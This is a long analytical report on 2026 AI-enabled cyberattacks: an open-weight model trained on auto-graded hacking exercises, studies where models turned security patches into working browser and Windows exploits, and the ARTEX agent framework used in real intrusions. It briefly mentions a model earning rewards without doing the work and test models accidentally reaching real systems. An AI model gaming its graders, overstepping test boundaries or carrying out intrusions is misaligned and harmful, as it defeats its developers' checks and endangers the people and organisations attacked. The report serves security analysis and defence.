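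According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai built each grader without giving it the reference solution, and accepted the grader only if it passed a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. The company also looked for ways the model could earn rewards without doing the work, but Irregular's results suggest it did not find them all.

Hacking suits this kind of training because a computer can often check the outcome, such as whether an input triggers a flaw or an exploit gains the specified access. Z.ai calls the resulting skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. "Emergent" is only partly right, since the company deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Apparently, the company did not expect the model to become so much better at exploiting them too. Anthropic had attributed Mythos Preview's skill to general improvements.

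General improvements also helped GLM-5.3. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* notes that it ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an outside test of difficult software projects. Training on programming projects that last for days also addresses the weaknesses, such as poor time management, that held gpt-oss back in OpenAI's worst-case test.

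OpenAI gained almost nothing from training on hacking exercises in that test, whereas Z.ai gained a great deal with a larger and more varied set of environments and a much stronger base model. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights could in principle have tried the same training, and SiliconANGLE reports that Z.ai built its training system on open-source software. Few groups have the staff and computing power to train on that scale, but a capable state does. The capability of the best open-weight model is therefore only a lower limit on what an attacker can build from published weights.

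### Cheaper training and a follower's advantage

The same amount of computing power also produces more capability than it used to. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had been the dominant cause of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power the models took.

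If developers need less computing power than people thought, a shortage of advanced chips will hold back their competitors less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an outside paper by Ho and colleagues from December 2025, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer who reaches the same level four months later needs about 55% of the original computing power, and one who reaches it seven months later needs about 35%.

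This assumes the follower knows the better methods, which companies often keep secret. Kaplan also wrote that computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a company with more of it can run more experiments and move the frontier again. Cheaper training can therefore let open developers quickly reach the level the frontier was at last spring without giving them the lead.

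### The distillation dispute

American officials and companies offer another explanation, that Chinese developers copy rivals' models through distillation. This gives the copying developer worked examples that might otherwise have taken a long time to produce. Anthropic's September report described one such campaign, run through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign developers of "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns". It argued that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but allow foreign companies to sell much cheaper products that look comparable on selected benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputes the claim about performance, because GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from, on unpublished tests. A distilled model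 can surpass the original because its developer can start with the stronger model's answers and then improve its own model by reinforcement learning.

In June, Axios reported Graphistry's suggestion that GLM-5.2 was distilled from American models. The report included no reply from Z.ai, and the suggestion remains unproven. Z.ai has said that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, but this neither confirms nor rules out distillation, which is usually a form of post-training. If GLM-5.2 contained distilled knowledge, GLM-5.3 would have inherited it.

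Distillation is less convincing as the main explanation for the jump in exploit-writing. To copy that skill directly, a developer would need many examples of a model using it, but only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, and Fable's classifiers were supposed to block exploit development. Anthropic reported one distillation campaign involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, so the restrictions did not fully prevent distillation. But automatically graded exercises are a simpler explanation for an improvement of this size, and they don't require access to anyone else's model. Account bans and identity checks could make distillation slower and more expensive, but they would not stop a developer from building its own exercises and continuing to train.

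## June to October 2026: how fast published fixes become working attacks

GLM-5.3 performed best when testers gave it a known flaw and asked for an exploit. Every published security fix points attackers to such a flaw. Two studies in 2026 measured how well models could turn a fix into a working attack. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in June, when few organisations could use it, and Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 in October, when anyone could download it.

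### Why a fix gives the flaw away

Suppose a program reserves space for 64 characters of a user's name but never checks how long the name is. The fix adds a check. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the added line and learn that longer names caused trouble in the old one. Specialists call this *patch diffing*. It is easiest when the source code is public. For Windows, they have to compare compiled programs, which have lost most of the names and structure that help people understand code.

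An attacker who knows where a flaw is still needs a reliable way to exploit it. Developing one used to take an expert days or weeks, which gave users time to update. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

The shortage of experts also helped people who never updated, because attackers could not get round to most flaws. According to Ezra and Zhang's *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (2026), an article from the venture capital firm a16z, attackers have been seen using only about 6% of published vulnerabilities. Timothée Chauvin, who worked on the Epoch AI study, thinks the main reason is that attackers lacked the time to exploit the rest.

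Xiao and colleagues also mention WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware outbreak that began 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix. An exploit developed by the NSA had leaked a month after the fix, so WannaCry is a better example of what happens when a working exploit is freely available and many machines remain unpatched than of slow patch diffing. The outbreak disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts.

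### Anthropic's study of Firefox and Windows

Anthropic published its study on 8 June. For the first part, the researchers chose 18 fixes to the component of Firefox that runs web pages' scripts. For each fix, the model received the source code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the component from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the test Mozilla's developers had written for each flaw, and the model had no internet access.

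The model first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. It then had to write an exploit that worked only on the old version and read a secret from a file the scripts should not be able to reach.

The second part covered 21 flaws that Microsoft had fixed in January and February in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The model worked from the compiled programs, an automatic reconstruction of their code, and Microsoft's short public notices. It started with an ordinary user's access to a Windows machine and had to gain full control.

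| Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash the old version (18 fixes) | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: working exploit | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: crash the system (21 fixes) | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: full control | 8 | 0 |

Anthropic sold Opus 4.8 to the public but tested it with its safeguards off. Two older public models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each produced one Firefox exploit. No public model gained full control of Windows, though Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts. The public models could often find and trigger a flaw but seldom turned it into an attack.

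Mythos Preview was also more reliable than Opus 4.8. In 50 attempts at each Firefox fix, it caused the right crash every time for seven fixes, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Half of the 18 fixes had been public for at least 19 days before Mozilla released the version containing them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each, and that the slowest took 5.7 hours.

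Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and administrators can use the ratings to decide what to patch first. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those and gained full control with one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. Microsoft based its ratings on what human researchers could do, so the ratings may now be a poor reason to postpone an update.

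Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator "with no specialized expertise" can turn a month of fixes into exploits in an afternoon. The study is better evidence for the speed than for the lack of expertise, because Anthropic's specialists built the test environment and no beginners took part. But Anthropic reported in April that engineers without security training had obtained a complete exploit overnight.

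The tests also covered only parts of an attack. The Firefox component ran outside the browser, so the exploits did not have to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine.

### Epoch AI's study of GLM-5.3

On 29 October, Epoch AI published a study of complete attacks on Firefox. Mozilla adds security fixes to its public source code before it ships them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a Firefox release, some simple tools and everything that was public on the day of that release. They told it to look for fixes that users did not have yet and let it work alone for up to 48 hours, according to the German news site KIberblick (*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). The model had to recognise which changes concerned security and decide which flaws to use.

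GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took about 12 hours. An attack counted as working if opening a web page was enough to make Firefox read a file on the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. Such an attack could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

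To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, the model needed a flaw that Mozilla had not yet fixed or made public, in addition to the published fixes. According to KIberblick, it found that flaw by itself in every attempt. Those results therefore partly reflect zero-day discovery. Other people with GLM-5.3 could presumably have found the same flaw, which was still in Firefox after Mozilla had spent months searching with stronger models. Epoch AI reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks harder but do not know whether it stops them.

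The widely quoted cost of $1,000 per version covers the computing for one successful attack after all the preparation was done. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports total spending of more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and an offline environment that reproduced what was public on each date. Someone attacking the current version would not need to reproduce past conditions, but would probably have to pay for some failed experiments.

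No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, intervened. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but they say their activity otherwise looked exactly like a real attacker's.

Similar attempts against Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues warn against concluding that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. But the study demonstrates an attack on only one browser and doesn't prove a general ability to exploit the patch gap.

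Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla saw signs that GLM-5.3 could exploit some of the flaws that stronger models had helped the company fix. Since February, Mozilla has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, so attackers have many more fixes to study.

### What the two studies show together

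| | Anthropic: Firefox | Anthropic: Windows | Epoch AI: Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview (restricted) | Mythos Preview (restricted) | GLM-5.3 (downloadable) |
| Starting point | One fix, already identified as a security fix | Compiled programs from before and after one fix | A whole release and all public information |
| Target | One component | A Windows machine, from an ordinary user's account | The complete browser |
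| Result | Exploits for 8 of 18 fixes | Exploits for 8 of 21 fixes | Attacks on 6 of 6 releases |
| Approximate cost | Not published | $2,000 per exploit | $1,000 per release |

GLM-5.3's six out of six does not show that it is better than Mythos Preview, because the two tests differed. Anthropic counted how many individual fixes Mythos Preview could exploit. Epoch AI required only one working attack per release, so GLM-5.3 could skip any fix that looked difficult. GLM-5.3 also had a far larger budget. At Z.ai's listed prices, $1,000 buys more than 200 million tokens, while Anthropic limited each attempt at a Firefox crash or exploit to three million. But GLM-5.3's task was harder in other ways, because it had to find the useful fixes itself and get through the complete browser's defences.

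Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights a little under five months after Mythos Preview came out in April. By October, a model that anyone could download was doing a related task on recent versions of a major browser. The five-month gap doesn't measure the lag in turning fixes into attacks, because neither study ran both models on the same fixes. Epoch AI also didn't test an open-weight model on Windows, where the attacker has no source code.

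Besides the exploit, a real attacker would still need to get the right people to open the web page, avoid security software and make use of what they steal. They would also have to act quickly, because most copies of Firefox update themselves and an exploit loses much of its value when the next version arrives. An attacker who has not prepared the rest of the campaign may miss the chance.

### How soon attackers strike and how long organisations take

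Attackers were speeding up well before these studies. Ezra and Zhang cite Mandiant's figures for the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in an attack. That time fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023. Attacks came, on average, one day before disclosure in 2024 and seven days before in 2025.

Most of that fall happened before AI agents were any good at this work, so they cannot explain it. Ezra and Zhang attribute the early attacks mostly to state groups and ransomware crews that were already breaking into internet-facing equipment before its makers had released fixes. Patching remains useful despite the negative average, which covers only the first known use of a flaw. Most attacks come later and, as Axios notes, hit organisations that have not installed an existing fix.

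Some individual cases are very fast. Digital Today reports that attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, less than ten hours after disclosure. In October 2026, details of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, leaked, and Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the fix came out. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, wrote that a deadline of seven or 30 days for installing updates "assumes a delay that no longer exists". We can't tell from these times whether the attackers used AI.

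The figures for defenders are less consistent. Ezra and Zhang's chart of patching times combines medians, averages and half-lives from different groups of organisations, so they ask readers to treat it as a rough band. At the fast end, Microsoft's automatic update service for companies typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of enrolled machines, and does not force a restart until day 11. An attacker who matched Mythos Preview's pace would have had all eight Windows exploits long before then.

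Companies have good reasons to delay installing fixes. An update can break other software, so they test it first, and installing it may mean taking a system offline. Routers and phones often take weeks or months to get a fix. Medical devices and factory controls may have to wait for scheduled maintenance, and some depend on the manufacturer for every change.

### Ways to shorten the gap

Mozilla has responded by updating Firefox more often. In September it moved from a new version every month to one every two weeks, as *Firefox is getting updates twice as fast from September* (Sneddon, 2026) had reported it would. With the smaller updates in between, users get a release about once a week. A Mozilla director called the schedule an "experiment" for now, according to TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule* (2026). Chrome also updates weekly.

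Weekly releases are an improvement on 19 days, but the six versions GLM-5.3 attacked came out over about 40 days, so Firefox was already releasing at roughly this rate. An attacker who starts on release day and needs two days still has about five days left before the next version. Mozilla can't keep shortening the interval, because a browser needs several days of testing and some users put off restarting it.

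Software makers can also reveal less. Mozilla again withholds the tests that accompany its fixes until the update ships. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that it also keeps reports of fixed flaws private until most users have updated. Withholding the tests denies attackers a shortcut, but Mythos Preview did not have the tests either. Ament and colleagues go further and recommend keeping the fixes themselves private until they are ready to ship.

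That secrecy is awkward for projects that develop everything in public, and it may not be enough. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer who found that his own agents could locate a flaw from a rough idea of it, well before the public fix. Projects would then have to keep even rumours of a flaw secret. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand objects on similar grounds to the customary 90-day wait before publication, arguing that the finder can no longer assume that nobody else has spotted the flaw.

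Mozilla also plans to stagger its fixes, so that fixes for flaws that let attackers run code are never exposed at the same time as fixes for sandbox escapes. Attackers could then learn at most half of what they need from the fixes. Mozilla has not said when it will start. This would make attacks harder, but GLM-5.3 found a missing part of an attack by itself in Epoch AI's tests, so staggering works only if the remaining flaws are hard to find.

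Organisations could also use AI agents to find and repair flaws in the software they run instead of waiting for its maker, as Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) imagines. Current models are not reliable enough to do this unattended. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 write fixes for six complex vulnerabilities under various conditions, and few of the fixes fully worked. Many blocked only some of the ways to exploit the flaw or changed how the program behaved. A skilled engineer can catch such mistakes, but that takes time.

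*Virtual patching* is more practical for equipment that nobody can update quickly. A filter in front of the vulnerable program blocks known attacks without changing the program. Xiao and colleagues see reducing the number of flaws as a more lasting solution, for example by rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust that prevent common memory errors. That would help even users who are slow to update, but rewriting old software takes far longer than the few hours or days these models took to produce exploits.

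## August to December 2026: ready-made attack agents and the rise in AI-assisted intrusions

The exploits that Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 wrote cover one stage of an intrusion. To run the other stages with little human help, an attacker needs an agent framework to plan the work and operate the tools. The Chinese espionage group of 2025 had to build its own framework, but in the summer of 2026 a Chinese developer published one that anyone could download for free.

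### What ARTEX does

The framework, ARTEX, is a tool for *penetration testing*, in which an organisation has specialists break into its own systems to find weak points. The user describes a goal in ordinary language. ARTEX starts several agents that specialise in different tasks, from scouting the target to copying out data, and turns their decisions into commands. The user then has very little to do, according to an FBI alert of 13 November, which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints.

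ARTEX has no model of its own. Users connect whichever one they prefer, as Cox explains in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (2026). The FBI's list of compatible models includes Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. Whenever a better model comes out, ARTEX users can get a stronger attack tool without changing the framework. If an AI company closes their account, they can switch to a different model.

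A framework can also make up for some of a model's weaknesses. Poor time management and clumsy tool use limited gpt-oss's performance in OpenAI's 2025 test. Dividing the work among several agents, as ARTEX does, can help with such problems.

### From release to first misuse

July is the better date for ARTEX's release. The FBI alert says that a developer called Autumn-27 released it that month on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August, but The Record, which published that article, used July six days later.

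The FBI dates the first malicious use to August at the latest, so the adoption lag was at most two months and may have been only days. The 2025 extortionist began using Claude Code about as quickly, but he had to direct it at each step.

Attackers could already run largely automated intrusions without ARTEX. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government that the country's digital ministry confirmed. In about four days, AI agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. Tenable, which sells security products, counts the attack as one of seven such incidents.

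### The South Korean financial companies

In the best-documented ARTEX campaign, between late September and early October, an attacker stole data from South Korean financial institutions. The American security company CrowdStrike described the campaign in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October. CrowdStrike had traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of the AI sessions, so it could see how the attacker had used the tools.

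Adam Meyers, who oversees the investigating team, considered the attacker relatively unskilled. When an interviewer in Moon's *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (2026) asked him what AI had enabled the attacker to do, he answered, "All of it." The AI tools found flaws in websites and carried out *SQL injection*, an old technique in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary input field. Meyers put equal weight on the victims' poor security. The attacker mostly got in through supporting systems for employees or loan brokers, which the companies had protected less well than their core banking systems.

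The FBI says the campaign exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. South Korean regulators confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies affecting roughly 100,000 people, but other attackers may be responsible for some of those incidents. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the suspect may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike could not confirm the link.

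This case is better evidence for Anthropic's claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" than most of Anthropic's own cases, because investigators had the attacker's session records. It also shows the claim's limits, since the attack was broad and fast but its known methods were ordinary, and better-protected systems might have stopped it.

### A withdrawal that came too late

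On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report, Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub. In a statement, the developer denied any connection with the attacks and said that malicious use went against the tool's purpose. The developer also said that ARTEX would become closed-source and would no longer be updated.

By then other people had copies, and in November Cox spoke to several who were still distributing the tool. The FBI also knew of modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition. Like an open-weight model, a framework can be copied and passed on, but much more easily. It is an ordinary program, and its user can rent a model rather than run one, which may take a rack of specialised processors.

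Much the same happened to a second tool, CyberStrikeAI. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that its maker discontinued the free version in November after attackers abused it, but that independent copies remained available. The NCSC named five frameworks besides ARTEX and said "different tools come and go".

Most criminals had been expected to get new capabilities as a finished product from other criminals. ARTEX was a finished product, but it came from a developer who said it was for authorised security testing. Attackers did not have to find a seller or risk paying a scammer, as some of WormGPT's customers had.

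### Other known victims

In the FBI's other main example, attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service for companies that manage other organisations' computers. They then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 environments belonging to those companies' own customers. The FBI does not say how many attempts succeeded. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed the attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, so a state-backed group and an apparently unskilled individual used the same free tool within weeks of each other.

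Amazon published its own findings on 13 November. It had seen several groups with links to China use ARTEX, including in a large operation to steal login credentials for AI models. The thieves used stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys, so their victims paid for the search. Another campaign used live deepfake video to try to get past cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks.

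The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November, after Politico reported it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called it an "AI-generated cybercampaign" (Cameron, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*, 2026). It was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

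The attack disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. The Commission caused some of the disruption itself by taking services offline as a precaution. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission notified some affected people, and its investigation was still open.

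Regnier confirmed the use of AI but did not name a tool. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified the tool as ARTEX (The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*, 2026). This is plausible, since CERT-EU would have had access to the evidence, but it is weaker than a public finding. The attacker remains unknown.

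### Intrusions in under three hours

According to the FBI, some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access (administrator-level control) in less than three hours. The FBI did not say how many did, or how long a typical intrusion took. The reported time covers only gaining access, and the attacker may not have taken anything by then.

Earlier in 2026, ShinyHunters affiliates had already gone from one stolen token to control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. With ARTEX, people who could not have built such an operation themselves could attack several targets at once at similar speed.

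The alert describes ARTEX's traffic as easy to notice. ARTEX tries many things quickly, and security products may well raise an alarm. But if nobody looks at the alarm until the next morning, a three-hour intrusion will be over. In a second notice, on 5 December, the FBI therefore recommended that organisations automatically cut off stolen credentials and isolate affected systems, then have staff review the decision.

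That advice is harder to follow than it sounds. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, had argued in September that defenders cannot automate as freely as attackers. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works and can try again when it does not. A defender's agent works on live systems, where a mistaken block can shut down the business. Some directors, he wrote, would see little difference between that and an outage caused by an attacker (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

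The two positions are compatible if organisations automate only steps they can easily undo. Staff can restore a login within minutes, but a bad change to a hospital's network may take much longer to repair. The NCSC suggests judging each automated action by factors including how far it reaches, how predictable it is and whether staff can reverse it.

### What the exposed installations show

ARTEX users control it through a web console, which some leave open to the internet. On 5 November, Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* that the internet-scanning company Censys had found 1,465 machines with exposed installations. The FBI's figure for early November was more than 1,600.

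These numbers are a minimum for the installations that existed at the time, because a scan from outside cannot find consoles behind a firewall or on a private network. They show that many people got the tool running, but they are not a count of attackers, because one person can run several installations and some may belong to legitimate testers, curious programmers or researchers studying the tool.

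TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the installations sat alongside other malicious tools, which would be about 150 machines. This figure is better evidence of bad intent than the total number of installations, though professional testers use many of the same programs as criminals. Neither figure measures how many attacks succeeded. Both may also miss well-run intelligence services, because users who leave an attack console open to strangers are probably not among the more careful ones.

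### The FBI's warnings

The November alert lists ten sectors that ARTEX users had targeted, including government, healthcare, energy and defence. It describes only the South Korean and ConnectWise campaigns as notable examples, though some coverage reported that attackers had breached all ten sectors.

In the following days, Microsoft's Outlook email service failed, JPMorgan Chase had problems with transactions, and American air traffic stopped after a botched equipment upgrade. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) reports that an FBI official said ARTEX did not appear to be connected to these or several other incidents. The FBI added that attackers were using "familiar techniques at machine speed".

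The December notice covers the whole class of tools, describing ARTEX as one example of a "broader shift toward SI-driven, largely automated cyberattacks". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term American agencies now use for AI. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that campaigns against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure had been running since at least October. The notice lists 102 internet addresses that defenders can look for, which is more than Anthropic published about the 2025 espionage campaign. But it names no victims, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these campaigns succeeded.

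### Signs of a rise

In June, the Five Eyes agencies had warned of a transformation within months. On 22 September, The Record reported that software makers had since issued fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

Both statements can be true. The first describes the summer, and the attacks on South Korean companies and the European Commission came later. Victims also take time to discover an intrusion and more time to disclose it, and the Commission took four weeks. The statements also differ in scope, since The Record was writing about attacks in general. If existing attackers switch to AI tools, AI-assisted attacks will rise even if the total does not.

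The NCSC gave no number, but Japan's privacy regulator did. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives how many reports the regulator received of unauthorised access to personal information. The April to August figures below are the total minus the later months.

| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
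| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

Reports were already increasing before ARTEX came out, then jumped about fivefold from September to October. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, so the real number of incidents was higher. The total of 260 million people affected since April is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once. Six incidents exposed the data of more than ten million people each. At the end of October, the government promised emergency measures.

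How much of the jump AI caused is much less clear. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese website Nippon.com, says that AI tools powered many of the attacks, but the regulator's totals do not count these separately. The number of reports can also grow faster than the number of break-ins. In December, the same site reported a surge in breaches through outside contractors (*Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan*, 2026). If an attacker breaks into a company that handles data for fifty others, all fifty may have to file a report. News of the first large breaches may also have led other companies to check their systems and find older intrusions.

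Even so, these explanations would have to account for a very large and sudden change. The timing fits the NCSC's observation, and Greig reports that investigators had implicated ARTEX in attacks on Japanese financial institutions. AI-assisted attacks probably contributed to the jump, but the published figures are not enough to estimate their share.

### Old weaknesses, found faster

In its November post, which Chismon co-wrote, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new. The agents used hacking programs that a typical attacker could already get. Their activity was noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

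According to the NCSC, the frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than a person, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. Martin reports that an agent can take minutes to find a password left in public code or a database connection that nobody remembered to protect. Such mistakes might once have gone unnoticed for years. The FBI likewise found ARTEX particularly good at breaking into neglected systems such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps and old services that nobody had switched off.

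Independent evidence supports the view that attackers don't need advanced exploits for this. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

Even preventable intrusions can be hard to prevent. A large organisation may have thousands of systems, some of them belonging to departments or suppliers that its security staff have never heard of. It used to be reasonably safe to leave the least important systems for later because few attackers would look for them. The rise in AI-assisted attacks has mostly affected organisations that left such systems unsecured. It does not show that criminals had acquired Mythos Preview's ability to write browser exploits.

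### Which model did the work?

An ARTEX attack combines a framework, a model that chooses the next step, and a way to reach that model. A victim usually sees only what the framework does, such as bursts of requests and login attempts. The framework's exchanges with the model pass between the attacker's server and wherever the model runs, so an investigator may recognise ARTEX from its traces without being able to tell which model it used.

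| Case | Evidence for ARTEX | What is public about the model |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial companies | The attacker's servers and AI session records | Claude Code, and probably several others |
| ConnectWise customers | Microsoft and the FBI | No model in the FBI alert |
| Theft of keys to AI models | Amazon | Hosted models, paid for with stolen keys |
| European Commission | An EU official, citing CERT-EU | "AI tools" |

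The South Korean case is a rare exception because investigators found the session records. AsiaOne names Claude Code. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) also lists DeepSeek v4.1-flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 as keywords. If the attacker used GLM-5.3 in the campaign, the adoption lag was only about a month from the release of the model's weights. However, keywords are weak evidence and don't show which model found the flaws or stole the data.

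The best general evidence comes from ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. The FBI says Chinese models were the most common there and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It attributes this to their balance of ability and low cost, and to the fact that they showed no visible safeguards when the user presented the work as penetration testing. This agrees with the earlier finding that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 either refused only openly malicious hacking requests or refused none. But the FBI published no percentages, and the installations investigators can examine may not be typical.

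The evidence does not show that open-weight models caused the rise. DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models and also sells access to them on its own servers, as other companies do. The FBI did not say whether attackers downloaded the models or used them on a company's servers. The models' weak safeguards help attackers in both cases, but only the use of downloaded copies results from publishing the weights. The FBI's categories also make the role of open weights harder to judge, because its list of "open-source or Chinese-origin" models includes Grok, from the American company xAI.

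Another part of the activity relies on stolen and resold access to hosted models. The NCSC mentioned illegal resellers alongside open models but did not say which mattered more. Amazon's case shows that ARTEX users could charge a whole operation to other people's keys. Attackers who use a cheap open-weight model don't need to steal keys, but those with plenty of stolen keys can afford a more capable closed model.

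ARTEX came out in July and GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. Both preceded the rise, so the timing does not establish what caused it. The popularity of DeepSeek's cheaper models suggests that GLM-5.3 was not the main cause. Attackers apparently needed only a model that was good enough to find common mistakes and cheap enough to run against many targets, rather than the strongest one they could download.

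For unskilled attackers, the framework was probably the more important of the recent additions, because suitable models were already on sale and these attackers had lacked the software to carry out intrusions with them. But a framework does nothing without a model, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the harm. Attackers who lost ARTEX had at least five other frameworks to choose from, and those who lost access to one model could connect another.

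## September to December 2026: the dispute over how much harm followed

By September 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because it feared what attackers would do with that skill, so GLM-5.3's release partly tested whether the fear was justified.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October that the cyber risk from open models had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. If Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that security incidents would have increased faster than they already were, but without a sudden leap in risk. In *Was I wrong about open models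 & cyber risks?*, which reprints the argument, Lambert (2026) also wrote that opponents of open weights had in effect predicted unprecedented damage to computer infrastructure and were "set up to be wrong". According to *GLM-5.3*, a summary by the hosting company Donweb, he thought the lack of serious attacks weakened the case for banning open models.

### What a quiet month can show

Five weeks is a short time to wait for evidence. The public learned of the extortion campaign three months after Claude Code's general release in 2025, and of the Chinese espionage campaign almost six months after the release. At that pace, the first reports of attacks with GLM-5.3 would appear between the end of November 2026 and late February 2027. They could take longer, because no company has logs of what people do with downloaded copies.

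Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that GLM-5.3 will lead to serious attacks, and that such attacks would have a one-in-five chance of becoming public within five weeks. Five weeks without reported attacks should then lower the 50% only to 44%. If the chance of the attacks becoming public in that time were four in five, it should fall to 17%. Lambert's evidence is therefore weak, because the public's ability to notice attacks quickly was poor.

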